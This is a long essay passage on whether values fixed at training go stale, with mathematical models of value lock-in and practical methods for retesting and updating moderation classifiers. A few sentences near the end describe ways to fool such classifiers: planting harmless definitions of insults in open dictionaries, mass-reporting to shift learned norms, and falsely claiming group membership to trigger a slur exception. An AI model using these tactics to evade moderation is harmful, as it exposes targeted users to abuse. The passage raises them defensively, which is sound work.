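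The nearest recent result comes from a different task. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier, built for an experiment, that predicted which questions on the Stack Exchange forums would attract the most engagement. A version trained only once declined gradually over the following months, while one retrained every quarter improved clearly after each retraining. The researchers measured ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, so this decline is not the artefact that affects the Italian and Reddit results. But engagement depends on people's current interests, which can change much faster than what counts as a threat or an insult.

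## Whether values fixed at training become wrong

A model that knows what people now think can still judge by a standard that most of them have given up. The reasoning that leads from fixed training to outdated values has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fixes the standards by which a model judges.
2. A population's norms change.
3. A good judgment depends on the norms that people hold now.
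4. Nobody updates the model.
5. Its judgments therefore get worse over time.

The conclusion also requires that the model's standards initially matched people's norms. Suppose people rate how much swearing they accept on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average is 4 in 2026 and rises by half a point a year. A model that applies a standard of 4 is two points too strict by 2030. A model that applies a standard of 6 is two points too permissive in 2026, matches the average in 2030, and is two points too strict by 2034.

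The second premise is the least controversial, although American opinion on abortion barely changed for thirty years. The other premises hold only for some models and some judgments.

### What training fixes

Pretraining text comes from many periods and places, so it does not give a model the norms of a single year. Post-training then favours some standards over others. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares post-training to an incomplete contract. A developer rewards certain outputs, much as an employer pays for certain results, but nobody can specify a reward for every situation in advance. A rule against "harmful bias", for example, leaves open what counts as harmful or biased in a particular setting.

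Instructions can fill some of these gaps. A platform can tell a model that members may call themselves by a reclaimed slur, and the model can apply that rule without any change to its weights. This works only for norms that someone has noticed and written down. People learn many other norms by watching how those around them behave and react. Stanczak and colleagues call the ability to judge what is appropriate in a given context "normative competence".

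In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have this ability. They set up small groups of language-model agents to discuss difficult exam questions. Two agents already followed a hidden norm, which a newcomer had to discover. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer; otherwise they replied only "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary, so that no model could know them from training. Some required agents to replace an ordinary word with an invented one, such as "brimble" for "because".

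A newcomer with access only to the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it. The component helped considerably, but results varied widely with the type of norm and the model the component used.

The next experiment gave the other agents personal habits that the community did not enforce. Models that followed the norm more often also copied more of these habits. In one case the norm was to include a symbol, but the model's description of the norm also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. Young children copy pointless actions too, but less often when copying puts them at a disadvantage. When Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits,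 such as opening with a sonnet, the models kept copying them. Norm-following fell by more than half for the component that had done best, and the newcomer's accuracy fell by as much.

A moderation model that learned norms this way could confuse what members often do with what they expect of one another. The test was harder than most real situations, though, because the norms served no purpose that a model could have used as a clue, and people who break a forum's rules usually get more explanation than "No response." The experiment therefore shows that current models are unreliable at inferring norms from observation alone, which is a good reason for platforms to state new norms explicitly.

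### Norms as facts and norms as authority

A judgment can depend on present norms in two ways. They may be facts that a model needs in order to apply its standard, or they may be the standard itself. A rule against demeaning people can stay the same for a century while its verdicts change, because the words and gestures that demean people change. Most judgments mix the two:

| Question for the model | What current convention settles | What it arguably does not settle |
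|---|---|---|
| Is this word an insult? | How readers will take it | Whether it is wrong to insult people |
| Is it rude to phone without warning? | Nearly everything | Whether to consider other people's time |
| Is this advertisement dishonest? | Which exaggerations customers expect | Whether it is acceptable to mislead them |
| Is this prank cruel? | Part of how humiliating the victim will find it | Whether the victim's suffering matters |

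The third premise is strongest for manners. Wynn and colleagues chose arbitrary norms partly because real societies have many of them, such as dress codes and greetings, which groups enforce even though nobody's welfare depends on them. Getting these norms right only means matching current practice. Cruelty is different, because the victim of a beating suffers just as much when onlookers approve. Honesty falls in between. Telling a host that dinner was delicious deceives nobody where everyone says it, but convention seems a poor excuse for lying to a customer about a loan.

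Stanczak and colleagues similarly distinguish norms, which are rules of behaviour for particular contexts, from values, which are broader ideals. A model can keep the same values while the norms it applies change. For many judgments, then, the model's information goes out of date over time, but its values do not become wrong. Comparisons with survey data suggest that even models' recent information about attitudes is rough.

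### Following norms, keeping principles or weighing reasons

More information will not help when people come to approve of something that the model condemns, and both sides agree on the facts.

One answer is that the model should follow norms as they change, because the people who live under a norm have a better claim to set it than a company that wrote down its values two years ago. If a widely used model keeps enforcing the old norm, a few developers in effect overrule millions of people who never chose them. Following current norms also makes the model's judgments easier to predict, because people usually know what their own community accepts.

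But norms can get worse, and rules against cruelty matter most when cruelty is popular. A model that followed majority opinion in a slaveholding society would have defended slavery. Opinion can also swing quickly. A model that followed American opinion on immigration would have switched sides between 2024 and 2025. Stable principles avoid both problems, and outsiders can check whether a model still applies them. But today's principles probably contain mistakes too. A developer who fixed a model's values in 1900 would have included many that hardly anyone defends now.

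Another option is to let standards change only for reasons that would still be good if the change were unpopular. For example, gay members of one forum might start calling each other by a word that used to be a slur, and people might stop reporting it. Members of another forum might get used to posts that mock photographs of homeless people, and stop reporting those. Reports fall in the same way on both forums, but only the first change has a good reason behind it, because the people whom the rule protected have decided that they no longer need it among themselves. The homeless people in the photographs haven't agreed to be mocked.

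This approach handles the two forums better than counting opinions does, but it requires the model to tell good reasons from bad ones, and the model may do so by the very standards in dispute. Someone with a clever argument could also talk it out of a sound rule. Leaving such changes to developers, who can consult the people affected, would reduce that risk but take longer.

Following current practice makes most sense for manners and the meanings of words, which depend mostly on how people currently behave and speak. It is hardest to justify when the people who approve of some conduct are not the ones it harms.

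### Learning from moral history

Researchers have tried to teach models how values change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that merely following current values tends to reinforce them, including moral mistakes that people have not yet noticed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 models to represent the people of different periods, with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world.

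An AI system then moved through the centuries, learning from the preferences of each period's stand-in. In one task it had to match current values, and in another it earned more for resembling values from further in the future. The researchers compared systems that simply followed each century's preferences with systems that extrapolated from earlier changes. They also used two training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the preferences directly. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a task:

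| Task | Training method | Best score by following | Best score by extrapolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match current values | DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| | RLHF | 4.28 | 6.75 |
| Anticipate later values | DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| | RLHF | 23.25 | 29.49 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF but not with DPO, which gave the best results on both tasks. Even at anticipating later values, the best system followed values as they changed, without extrapolating. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and they found that their historical models reflected past values only to a limited extent. One likely reason is that Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before any medieval writing.

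The scoring also rewards a system for coming closer to whatever people believed later. This is progress only if values improved over the period. If they had declined, the system would have learned to anticipate the decline just as readily. The paper mentions an alternative that avoids this assumption, in which AI systems help people with moral reasoning, but does not test it.

### Replacing models and revising their values

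The fourth premise, that nobody updates the model, is true of a released model's weights but often false of the product people use, because developers frequently replace their models and can revise the intended values at the same time. OpenAI publishes its intended values in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced an earlier revision that added an explicit commitment to intellectual freedom.

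On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

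That default shows how a written standard can stay fixed while its application changes. The phrase "relevant social norms" could remain in the Spec for ten years and refer to different norms by the end. It would keep the model's judgments current only if the model had up-to-date information about those norms.

Revising the document that describes a model's values does not immediately change the model. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). The revision itself may not have changed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice.

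Replacing a model therefore lets developers correct outdated values, but it doesn't ensure that they will. A developer can also move a model's values away from public opinion. And anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it for as long as they like, even after the developer replaces it.

### Value lock-in

The argument also assumes that norms change independently of the model, but if enough people rely on a model, it may slow that change. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) calls this value lock-in and connects it with "frozen moments", in which a technology preserves the social arrangements of the time it was built.

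A model may continue to apply old norms and may also make them harder to change. Examples of change include the use of "they" for a single person and the reclaiming of "queer" by the people it was used against as a slur. If writing software kept correcting the singular "they" and a filter kept deleting "queer", fewer people would see these uses, and both would probably spread more slowly.

The way a model chooses words can strengthen this effect. Suppose 60% of the sentences about doctors in its training text use "he". A model that always picks the most probable word will write "he" every time. If people imitate the model, or later models train on its output, the share of "he" in new text will rise above 60%. A model that picks words at random in proportion to their probability would keep the share at 60%.

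This argument was largely about what could happen. Weidinger and colleagues cite Lazaridou and colleagues' finding that models predict newer text less well as evidence that models need updating. That finding concerns outdated models and does not show that a model has held back anyone's values.

### A mathematical model of lock-in

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, turned the concern into equations. They imagine a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values. V is the user's position on some scale of values, and M is the assistant's estimate of that position. E stands for the "environment", meaning the values that would serve people best in current conditions. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate and the user's values shift:

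change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, α is how strongly it pulls the user towards that estimate, and w is how quickly the user learns from the environment.

Now leave out social influence and random exploration, and let the environment move at a constant speed v. Eventually the user and the assistant's estimate move at speed v as well, with constant gaps between them. The first equation then gives the user's lead over the assistant's estimate:

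v = λ(V − M), so V − M = v/λ

Substituting this into the second equation gives the user's distance behind the environment:

v = −α × v/λ + w(E − V), so E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

Both formulas agree with the steady-state results that Tomašev and colleagues derive. With v = 0.01, w = 0.1, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the gaps are:

| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| User behind the environment | 0.5, or 50 steps | 0.1, or 10 steps |
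| Assistant's estimate behind the user | 0.2, or 20 steps | |
| Assistant's estimate behind the environment | 0.7, or 70 steps | |

Calculating a single step confirms the first figure. The assistant pulls the user back by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the environment pulls the user forward by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The user therefore advances by 0.01, the same as the environment. Leaving out social influence doesn't change the result for the average user, because people's effects on one another cancel out when everyone faces the same environment.

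The gap between the user's values and the assistant's estimate, v/λ, does not depend on α, so users would find the assistant equally close to their own values whether it had no influence on them or had set them back by 40 steps. In the paper, the chance that people use the assistant depends only on this gap. At the default setting, a gap of 0.2 means they use it 82% of the time, however far behind the environment they have fallen. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

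### What drives the result

The assistant in these equations can only pull users towards their own past, so any influence it has will slow them down while the environment is moving. Real assistants also bring people new information and arguments, which can move them away from their earlier beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

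In the equations, the environment is also right by definition. If society were becoming crueller, the same assistant would slow its users' move toward cruelty, and the gap of 0.5 would be a benefit. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish harmful change from useful adaptation, and that attachment to older values might sometimes protect people.

The assistant multiplies the user's gap by 1 + α/λ, which is 5 in this example but only 2 at the paper's default settings. If the assistant updated its estimate four times as quickly, the gap would be 0.2 instead of 0.5. These settings are assumptions, not measurements of real people or assistants.

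Lock-in is not permanent in this model. If the environment jumps once and then stays still, the user needs about 130 steps to close 90% of the gap with the settings above, compared with about 23 without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after a large shock, but they also prove that the effects of any shock eventually fade. They propose an assistant that weakens its influence when its user falls behind the environment. It would need a way to tell which values suit current conditions, and people disagree about which values do.

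An extension of the model comes closer to values fixed at training. It adds a constant set of values C, chosen by the developer, which pulls on the assistant's estimate with strength k:

change in M = λ(V − M) + k(C − M)

If k is also 0.05, the assistant pulls the user towards C as hard as the environment pulls the other way. If the environment stays still, the user settles halfway between it and C. If the environment keeps moving and C does not, the user moves at half the environment's speed and falls another 0.005 behind at every step, without limit. The developer can stop the gap from growing by revising C between models.

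In another extension, the environment responds to people's values, as when laws follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues add a pull of strength κ from the environment towards the average user. With κ = 0.05 and the original settings, society changes by 0.0067 per step without assistants and by 0.0029 with them, less than half as fast. But adding the pull also shrinks the gap between the user and the environment from 0.5 to 0.14, and the gap between the user and the assistant's estimate from 0.2 to 0.06, because society is changing more slowly. If anything like this happened in reality, a model might agree closely with the public in a survey partly because it had slowed the change in the public's values.

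### Signs of a feedback loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger kind of lock-in, in which a population settles permanently on a false belief. In the paper's mathematical model, many users and one language model estimate the same unknown number. Users gather evidence and tell the language model what they believe, and it combines their beliefs into an answer. Users treat this answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own beliefs, so they count their earlier opinions twice.

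Let a be the weight that the model gives to each user's belief and b the weight that users give to the model's. The population locks in a false belief if:

number of users × a × b > 1

With 100 users, early errors become permanent when both weights are slightly above 0.1, because confidence recycled through the model then grows faster than the evidence people gather. Below the threshold, the population reaches the truth. A larger population does not automatically cross that threshold, because people may trust a summary of millions of opinions less than the views of a few friends. The theorem also concerns a quantity with a true value, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one.

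Qiu and colleagues next simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave the simulated people opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum and had them repeatedly consult an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On each of the four topics, the opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can in principle produce agreement, but copies of one language model are likely to agree more readily than real people.

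The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations with 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, then checked whether the trend bent suddenly on the dates when ChatGPT switched to a new model version. People's interests usually change gradually, so a bend on exactly one of those dates suggests that the new version had an effect.

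On the main measure, the trend bent towards less variety at all three switches that could be tested. Overall, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All six of its measures showed a shift towards less variety after an update, but only two of the shifts were statistically significant, and the shift on the main measure was not.

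Even a clear drop in variety would not show that anyone's values had changed, because the data record what people typed, not what they believed. People might also ask about different things because a new version refuses certain subjects or is better at certain tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's replies for some users. This would separate the effect of the replies from other changes that happened at the same time.

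## Estimating when to retest and choosing what to update

A team that runs a safety classifier has to decide when to test it again and what to change if it has got worse. Researchers have not established a standard interval, because performance falls at very different rates on different tasks. A team can still make a rough estimate from a few quantities, most of which it can measure itself.

### A simple estimate

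Some harmful messages depend on a word, meaning or norm that is newer than the classifier's training data. The rest use familiar language and break familiar norms. Let q(t) be the share of harmful messages that depend on something new, t months after the training cutoff. If the classifier misses a share e_old of the familiar messages and a share e_new of the new ones, its overall miss rate is a weighted average:

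error(t) = (1 − q(t)) × e_old + q(t) × e_new = e_old + q(t) × (e_new − e_old)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 10% of familiar messages and 50% of new ones. On a slow-changing forum q grows by one percentage point a month, and on a fast-changing one by four:

| Months after cutoff | q, slow forum | Missed, slow forum | q, fast forum | Missed, fast forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
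| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 11.2% | 12% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 6% | 12.4% | 24% | 19.6% |
| 12 | 12% | 14.8% | 48% | 29.2% |

If q grows by g a month, the miss rate reaches a chosen limit after this many months:

t = (limit − e_old) ÷ (g × (e_new − e_old))

The classifier reaches a 15% limit after 0.05 ÷ (0.01 × 0.40) = 12.5 months on the slow forum and after 3.1 months on the fast one. These months count from the training cutoff, not from the day the team installs the model. If a developer releases a model five months after its cutoff, the classifier already misses 18% of harmful messages on the fast forum at release.

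Steady growth in q cannot last, since q would reach 100% on the fast forum after 25 months. Some new words also drop out of use before anyone retests the classifier, and q counts only what people are writing now, so it should eventually grow more slowly or level off.

The same formula works for false flags if q is the share of harmless messages that depend on something new. It also helps to separate new words from new norms. A model can often infer an unfamiliar word's meaning from context, but a classifier that consistently applies an old norm will be wrong almost every time after the norm reverses. Suppose 10% of harmful messages depend on new words and 2% break a norm that has become stricter. If the classifier misses half of the first group, all of the second and 10% of the rest, its miss rate is 10% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.02 × 90% = 15.8%. The stricter norm affects a fifth as many messages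 as the new words but adds nearly half as many misses.

### Which quantities researchers have measured

Any team with labelled messages from before the cutoff can measure e_old, but can only estimate e_new from substitutes. For example, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not even partially define 30% of newer Korean words after seeing each in a sentence, though the rate of wrong verdicts may differ from the rate of failed definitions. If e_new were 30%, the slow forum would take 25 months to reach the limit, twice as long as at 50%.

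The least known quantity is q. No published study appears to have measured it on a working platform, and a team cannot estimate it by counting new words, because a few words can affect many verdicts. Instead, the team could have people read a random sample of harmful messages and mark those that depend on something newer than the cutoff. If they mark 82 out of 680, q is about 12%. If the classifier misses half of those 82, the 95% interval for e_new runs from about 39% to 61%. With that range, the slow forum would reach the limit between 10 and 17 months after the cutoff.

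### How many examples a retest needs

To find out whether the miss rate has really risen, a team can compare samples of harmful messages from two periods. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each period needs about this many harmful messages:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 10% to 15%, n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680. People have to read many more comments than that to find them:

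| Rise in the miss rate | Harmful messages per period | Comments to read if 6.5% are harmful | Comments to read if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 | 59,000 | 384,000 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 10,500 | 68,000 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 3,000 | 20,000 |

The sample must include comments that the classifier accepted, because these contain all the abuse it missed. A team can read fewer comments by sampling more heavily from those that users reported, then weighting the results to correct for this. Abuse that nobody reports will appear only in the part of the sample drawn at random.

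Small forums may never collect enough harmful comments to retest in time. A forum with 10,000 comments a month, 1% of them harmful, needs seven months to collect 680 harmful comments. If its language changes quickly, the model's miss rate will have passed 20% by then.

Comparing the old classifier with a possible replacement on the same messages takes fewer examples than comparing one classifier's performance across periods. Suppose 8% of harmful messages are caught only by the replacement and 3% only by the old classifier. About 340 harmful messages from a single period are enough to detect that five-point difference. This comparison helps a team decide whether to switch, but it cannot show whether the old classifier has deteriorated.

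### When an event breaks the estimate

Suppose a political scandal reaches the slow forum in the fourth month and makes another 30% of harmful messages depend on new terms. This would raise q from 4% to 34% and the miss rate from 11.6% to 23.6%. A team that had scheduled its retest for the twelfth month would find out eight months late. Forecasting from recent scores has the same weakness, because scores from before the scandal don't reflect its effects.

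The effect may also disappear quickly. Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, studied three years of Reddit comments. In September 2018, 107 of the 5,000 political comments in their test set contained part of the surname of Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee for the US Supreme Court. In the months after December, the number never exceeded nine.

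A fixed retesting schedule is therefore inadequate on its own. Teams can also retest when an election, attack or epidemic begins, or when words that were rare in older comments suddenly become common. They can then check the comments that contain those words, though a jump in word frequency does not prove that any label has changed.

### Matching the remedy to the change

Once a retest finds a problem, the wrong verdicts usually indicate what has changed:

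| What has changed | What to update first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A word is new or has a new meaning | Definitions that the model can look up | Nobody has explained the word yet, or the model sees no need to look it up |
| People write about new topics in new ways | Labelled examples | The examples reflect one month's arguments |
| The platform has changed a rule | A written policy that the classifier reads | The model mishandles exceptions |
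| Readers react differently to the same words | New labels for old and new messages | The labels reflect one group's view |
| Public attitudes have moved | Recent survey results in the prompt | The model predicts opinion correctly but judges by another standard |

### Fresh labels and further pretraining

A team can collect recent comments and have people label them, or it can continue pretraining the underlying model on recent text without labels, which takes much less human work. Röttger and Pierrehumbert compared these options using BERT, a small language model from Google. The model had to work out which of five political forums a comment came from. Some versions learned from the same month as the test comments, and others from an equal amount of text spread over all 36 months. These are the average macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

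| Further pretraining | 2,000 labels, all months | 2,000 labels, test month | 20,000 labels, all months | 20,000 labels, test month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.95 | 37.59 | 43.21 | 45.41 |
| Reddit news comments, all months | 39.11 | 40.19 | 43.84 | 46.02 |
| Reddit news comments, test month | 39.01 | 40.38 | 43.81 | 46.12 |

Labels from the test month helped in every row. Pretraining on Reddit comments also helped, especially when labels were scarce, but it made no clear difference whether those comments came from the test month. From up-to-date pretraining, the model mostly learned names in the news, such as Rex Tillerson, whom Donald Trump dismissed as secretary of state in March 2018. People used the same names on several of the forums, so knowing them did little to help the model tell the forums apart. Learning new vocabulary would likewise do little to help a safety classifier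 if abusive and polite commenters used it equally often.

The advantage of fresh labels also shrank quickly. Without further pretraining, classifiers trained on 20,000 labels from the test month scored 5.09% higher than those trained on labels from all months. When tested on comments from one month later, they scored 1.11% higher. A deployed classifier is always trained on past comments, so 1.11% is closer to what a team could expect from monthly labels. It may be somewhat too low, because the comparison classifiers were also trained on labels from after the test month, which a team would not have.

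Training on a single month's labels can fit a classifier to a passing trend. The classifier trained on labels from December 2019 did 10.3% worse on comments from April 2017 than the one trained on all months. If an old argument returns, a classifier trained only on last month's arguments may fail. Mixing recent labels with older ones reduces this risk, as long as someone removes old labels that are no longer right.

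New labels can also reflect only one group's view. Suppose 70% of younger readers and 20% of older readers find a comment abusive, and a forum has equal numbers of each. Then 45% of the forum's readers find it abusive. If all the annotators are young, most will label it abusive, and hiring more young annotators will only make the team more confident in that label. New labels can also reflect an old view if annotators follow outdated guidelines, as Florio and colleagues suspected in their study of Italian tweets. To detect either problem, a team can record who gave each label and have different people relabel some messages a few months later.

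Further pretraining keeps a model up to date with general language use. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) updated a small Twitter model every three months with 4.2 million new tweets. Models that went a year without an update predicted new tweets worse, with a perplexity-like score almost 10% higher. The initial training on 90 million tweets took about fifteen days on eight graphics processors, and each update used about a twentieth as many tweets.

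Better prediction did not lead to better hate speech detection. On a standard test, the model trained on tweets up to 2019 had a macro F1 of 58.1, and the one trained on tweets up to 2021 had 55.1. The test tweets date from 2018 or earlier, so training on more recent language could not help the newer model. Even so, a team cannot assume that a better language model will make a better classifier.

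*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether updates can replace training from scratch for larger models. Models with 3 billion parameters were trained on 114 monthly web crawls from 2013 to 2024, one month at a time. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months, a practice called replay, the updated model roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, using 2.6 times less computation. Without replay, the model forgot much of the older text.

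Replay was less useful where language changed quickly. It improved prediction of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. It worsened prediction of text from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and of the documentation for PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Replay may also work poorly for slang, because old text could reinforce old meanings, but Li and colleagues did not test slang or safety decisions. Further pretraining can also damage what a model learned in post-training, including how to follow instructions, so a developer may have to repeat post-training.

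### Looking up definitions and current rules

Retrieval, which adds relevant text to the prompt, can help models with new words. Web search tripled the share of new Korean words that GPT-5.6 Sol could define exactly. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was therefore too pessimistic about language when it listed retrieval as a way to update facts and specialist knowledge, but not language or values.

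The best evidence on changing rules comes from law. *Asking For An Old Friend* includes 115 questions about German statutes that legislators amended after the tested models' cutoffs. In one, a tenant objects to a landlord's notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome and with fully correct reasoning:

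| Sources available | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Statutes in force on the date in question | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could reach the right answer by luck while applying the old law. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 questions when it had no sources, and ChatGPT-5.1 declined none.

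The successful system found the date in the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date, and searched the rest. Accuracy fell substantially without the date filter. Web search had particular trouble with older law. In a separate set of questions about superseded provisions, it scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones.

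A platform could store its own rules in the same way. This would help with appeals, where a moderator may need the rule that applied when the member posted the comment. Slang is harder, because no authority publishes dated versions of what an insult means. The legal system's questions came from its own database, so the database always contained the right provision, but a slang dictionary may not contain the right definition. Some online dictionaries also accept entries from anyone, so a group could plant a harmless definition of an insult it uses.

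### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional classifier infers the policy behind its labels from thousands of examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy and a message as input, reason about how the policy applies and classify the message. A developer can change the rule these models apply by editing the written policy.

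This is the most direct fix when a platform's rule change has changed the correct labels. It helps less with new words. A policy against "demeaning names" does not identify "gammon" as one, so someone has to add it to the policy or the model has to infer it from the comment.

A model that reads a policy may still apply it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict under every policy was right. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the safeguard models.

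Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested harder policies. Models had to list every rule that a conversation broke. At the first level each rule stood alone, at the second some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and at the third the whole policy used invented concepts. These are the percentages of completely correct lists:

| | Separate rules (about 16) | Exceptions and conditions (about 29) | Invented concepts (about 33) |
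|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Longer policies are harder to apply without any mistakes. If a model judges each of k rules correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability a^k. GPT-5.5's scores at the first two levels both correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule, so the greater number of rules could explain its drop from 54.0 to 35.3. The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gives 94% and then 87%, so exceptions and conditions probably did make it less accurate. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of that loss, but required about 29 verdicts per conversation instead of one.

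Platforms need exceptions to their rules when norms loosen, as with reclaimed slurs. Zhang and colleagues report that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, and overlooked other evidence that it did not apply. An abuser might benefit from this mistake by falsely claiming to belong to the group a slur targets.

Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing power. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to select which messages the reasoning model examines. Those classifiers can become outdated too. If they forward only 60% of abuse that uses new slang, and the reasoning model catches 90% of what it receives, the whole system catches 54% of that abuse, even if the policy is up to date.

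Newer models take less time. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a model that compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps and reportedly runs about eleven times as fast as a comparable model that writes its reasoning out. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat.

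Before relying on any of these models, a team should check that changing the policy changes the verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this by keeping an image the same and switching to a policy that requires the opposite decision. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, changing permissions, thresholds and exceptions while keeping the record of an AI agent's actions fixed. A forum could save comments affected by each amendment and check that their verdicts change while verdicts on other comments do not.

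Written policies cannot cover norms that nobody has noticed. *LiSA* (2026) proposes learning some of them from corrections that users report. The underlying classifier stays fixed, and a separate memory turns the reports into rules, applying broad ones only when they have enough support. But reports are a biased sample because they come from people who choose to complain. An organised group could submit many reports and make its own preference look like the whole forum's norm.

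### Training on successive surveys

Surveys offer a more systematic record of attitudes. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) used three waves of the World Values Survey, conducted between 2006 and 2018, to train and test models that predict how opinion changes. They divided respondents by age, sex, education and income into 23 American and 28 Chinese groups. They trained the models on the change between the first two waves, then gave them each group's second-wave answers and had them predict the third. Some versions also received an analysis of three relevant news events.

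On questions that appeared in all three waves, GLM4-9B, a small Chinese model, scored 54.1 out of 100 for the American groups without training or earlier answers. Training with the earlier answers raised its score to 76.1, and adding events raised it to 80.2. For the Chinese groups, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 59.8 to 71.2 and then to 81.8 with the same additions.

These gains do not show that the models learned how values change. The main comparison lacks a baseline that repeats each group's previous answer, which could score well because most opinions change slowly. Pi and colleagues also reduced each group's answers to the most common one, which can hide a large change, as it would have for Bangladeshi opinion on army rule. The models came out years after the last wave, so their training text may have included its results.

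Irrelevant news can make predictions worse. In a test without extra training, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3 for the Chinese groups when it had only their previous answers, 72.2 with three well-chosen events, and 49.6 with three events picked at random. Automatically adding the day's headlines to a prompt could therefore hurt predictions more than it helps them.

Surveys conducted every five or six years are too infrequent to track slang or sudden political swings. For attitudes that change more slowly, it is cheaper to put the latest survey result in the prompt, which gives a model information that naming the current year does not.

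### Testing the replacement

An update that fixes one fault can introduce another. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 safety classifiers, including successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard. From version 2 to version 4, recall on harmful content from messaging and posting platforms rose from 36% to 55%, while recall on violations of rules drawn from the EU's data protection law fell from 60% to 3%.

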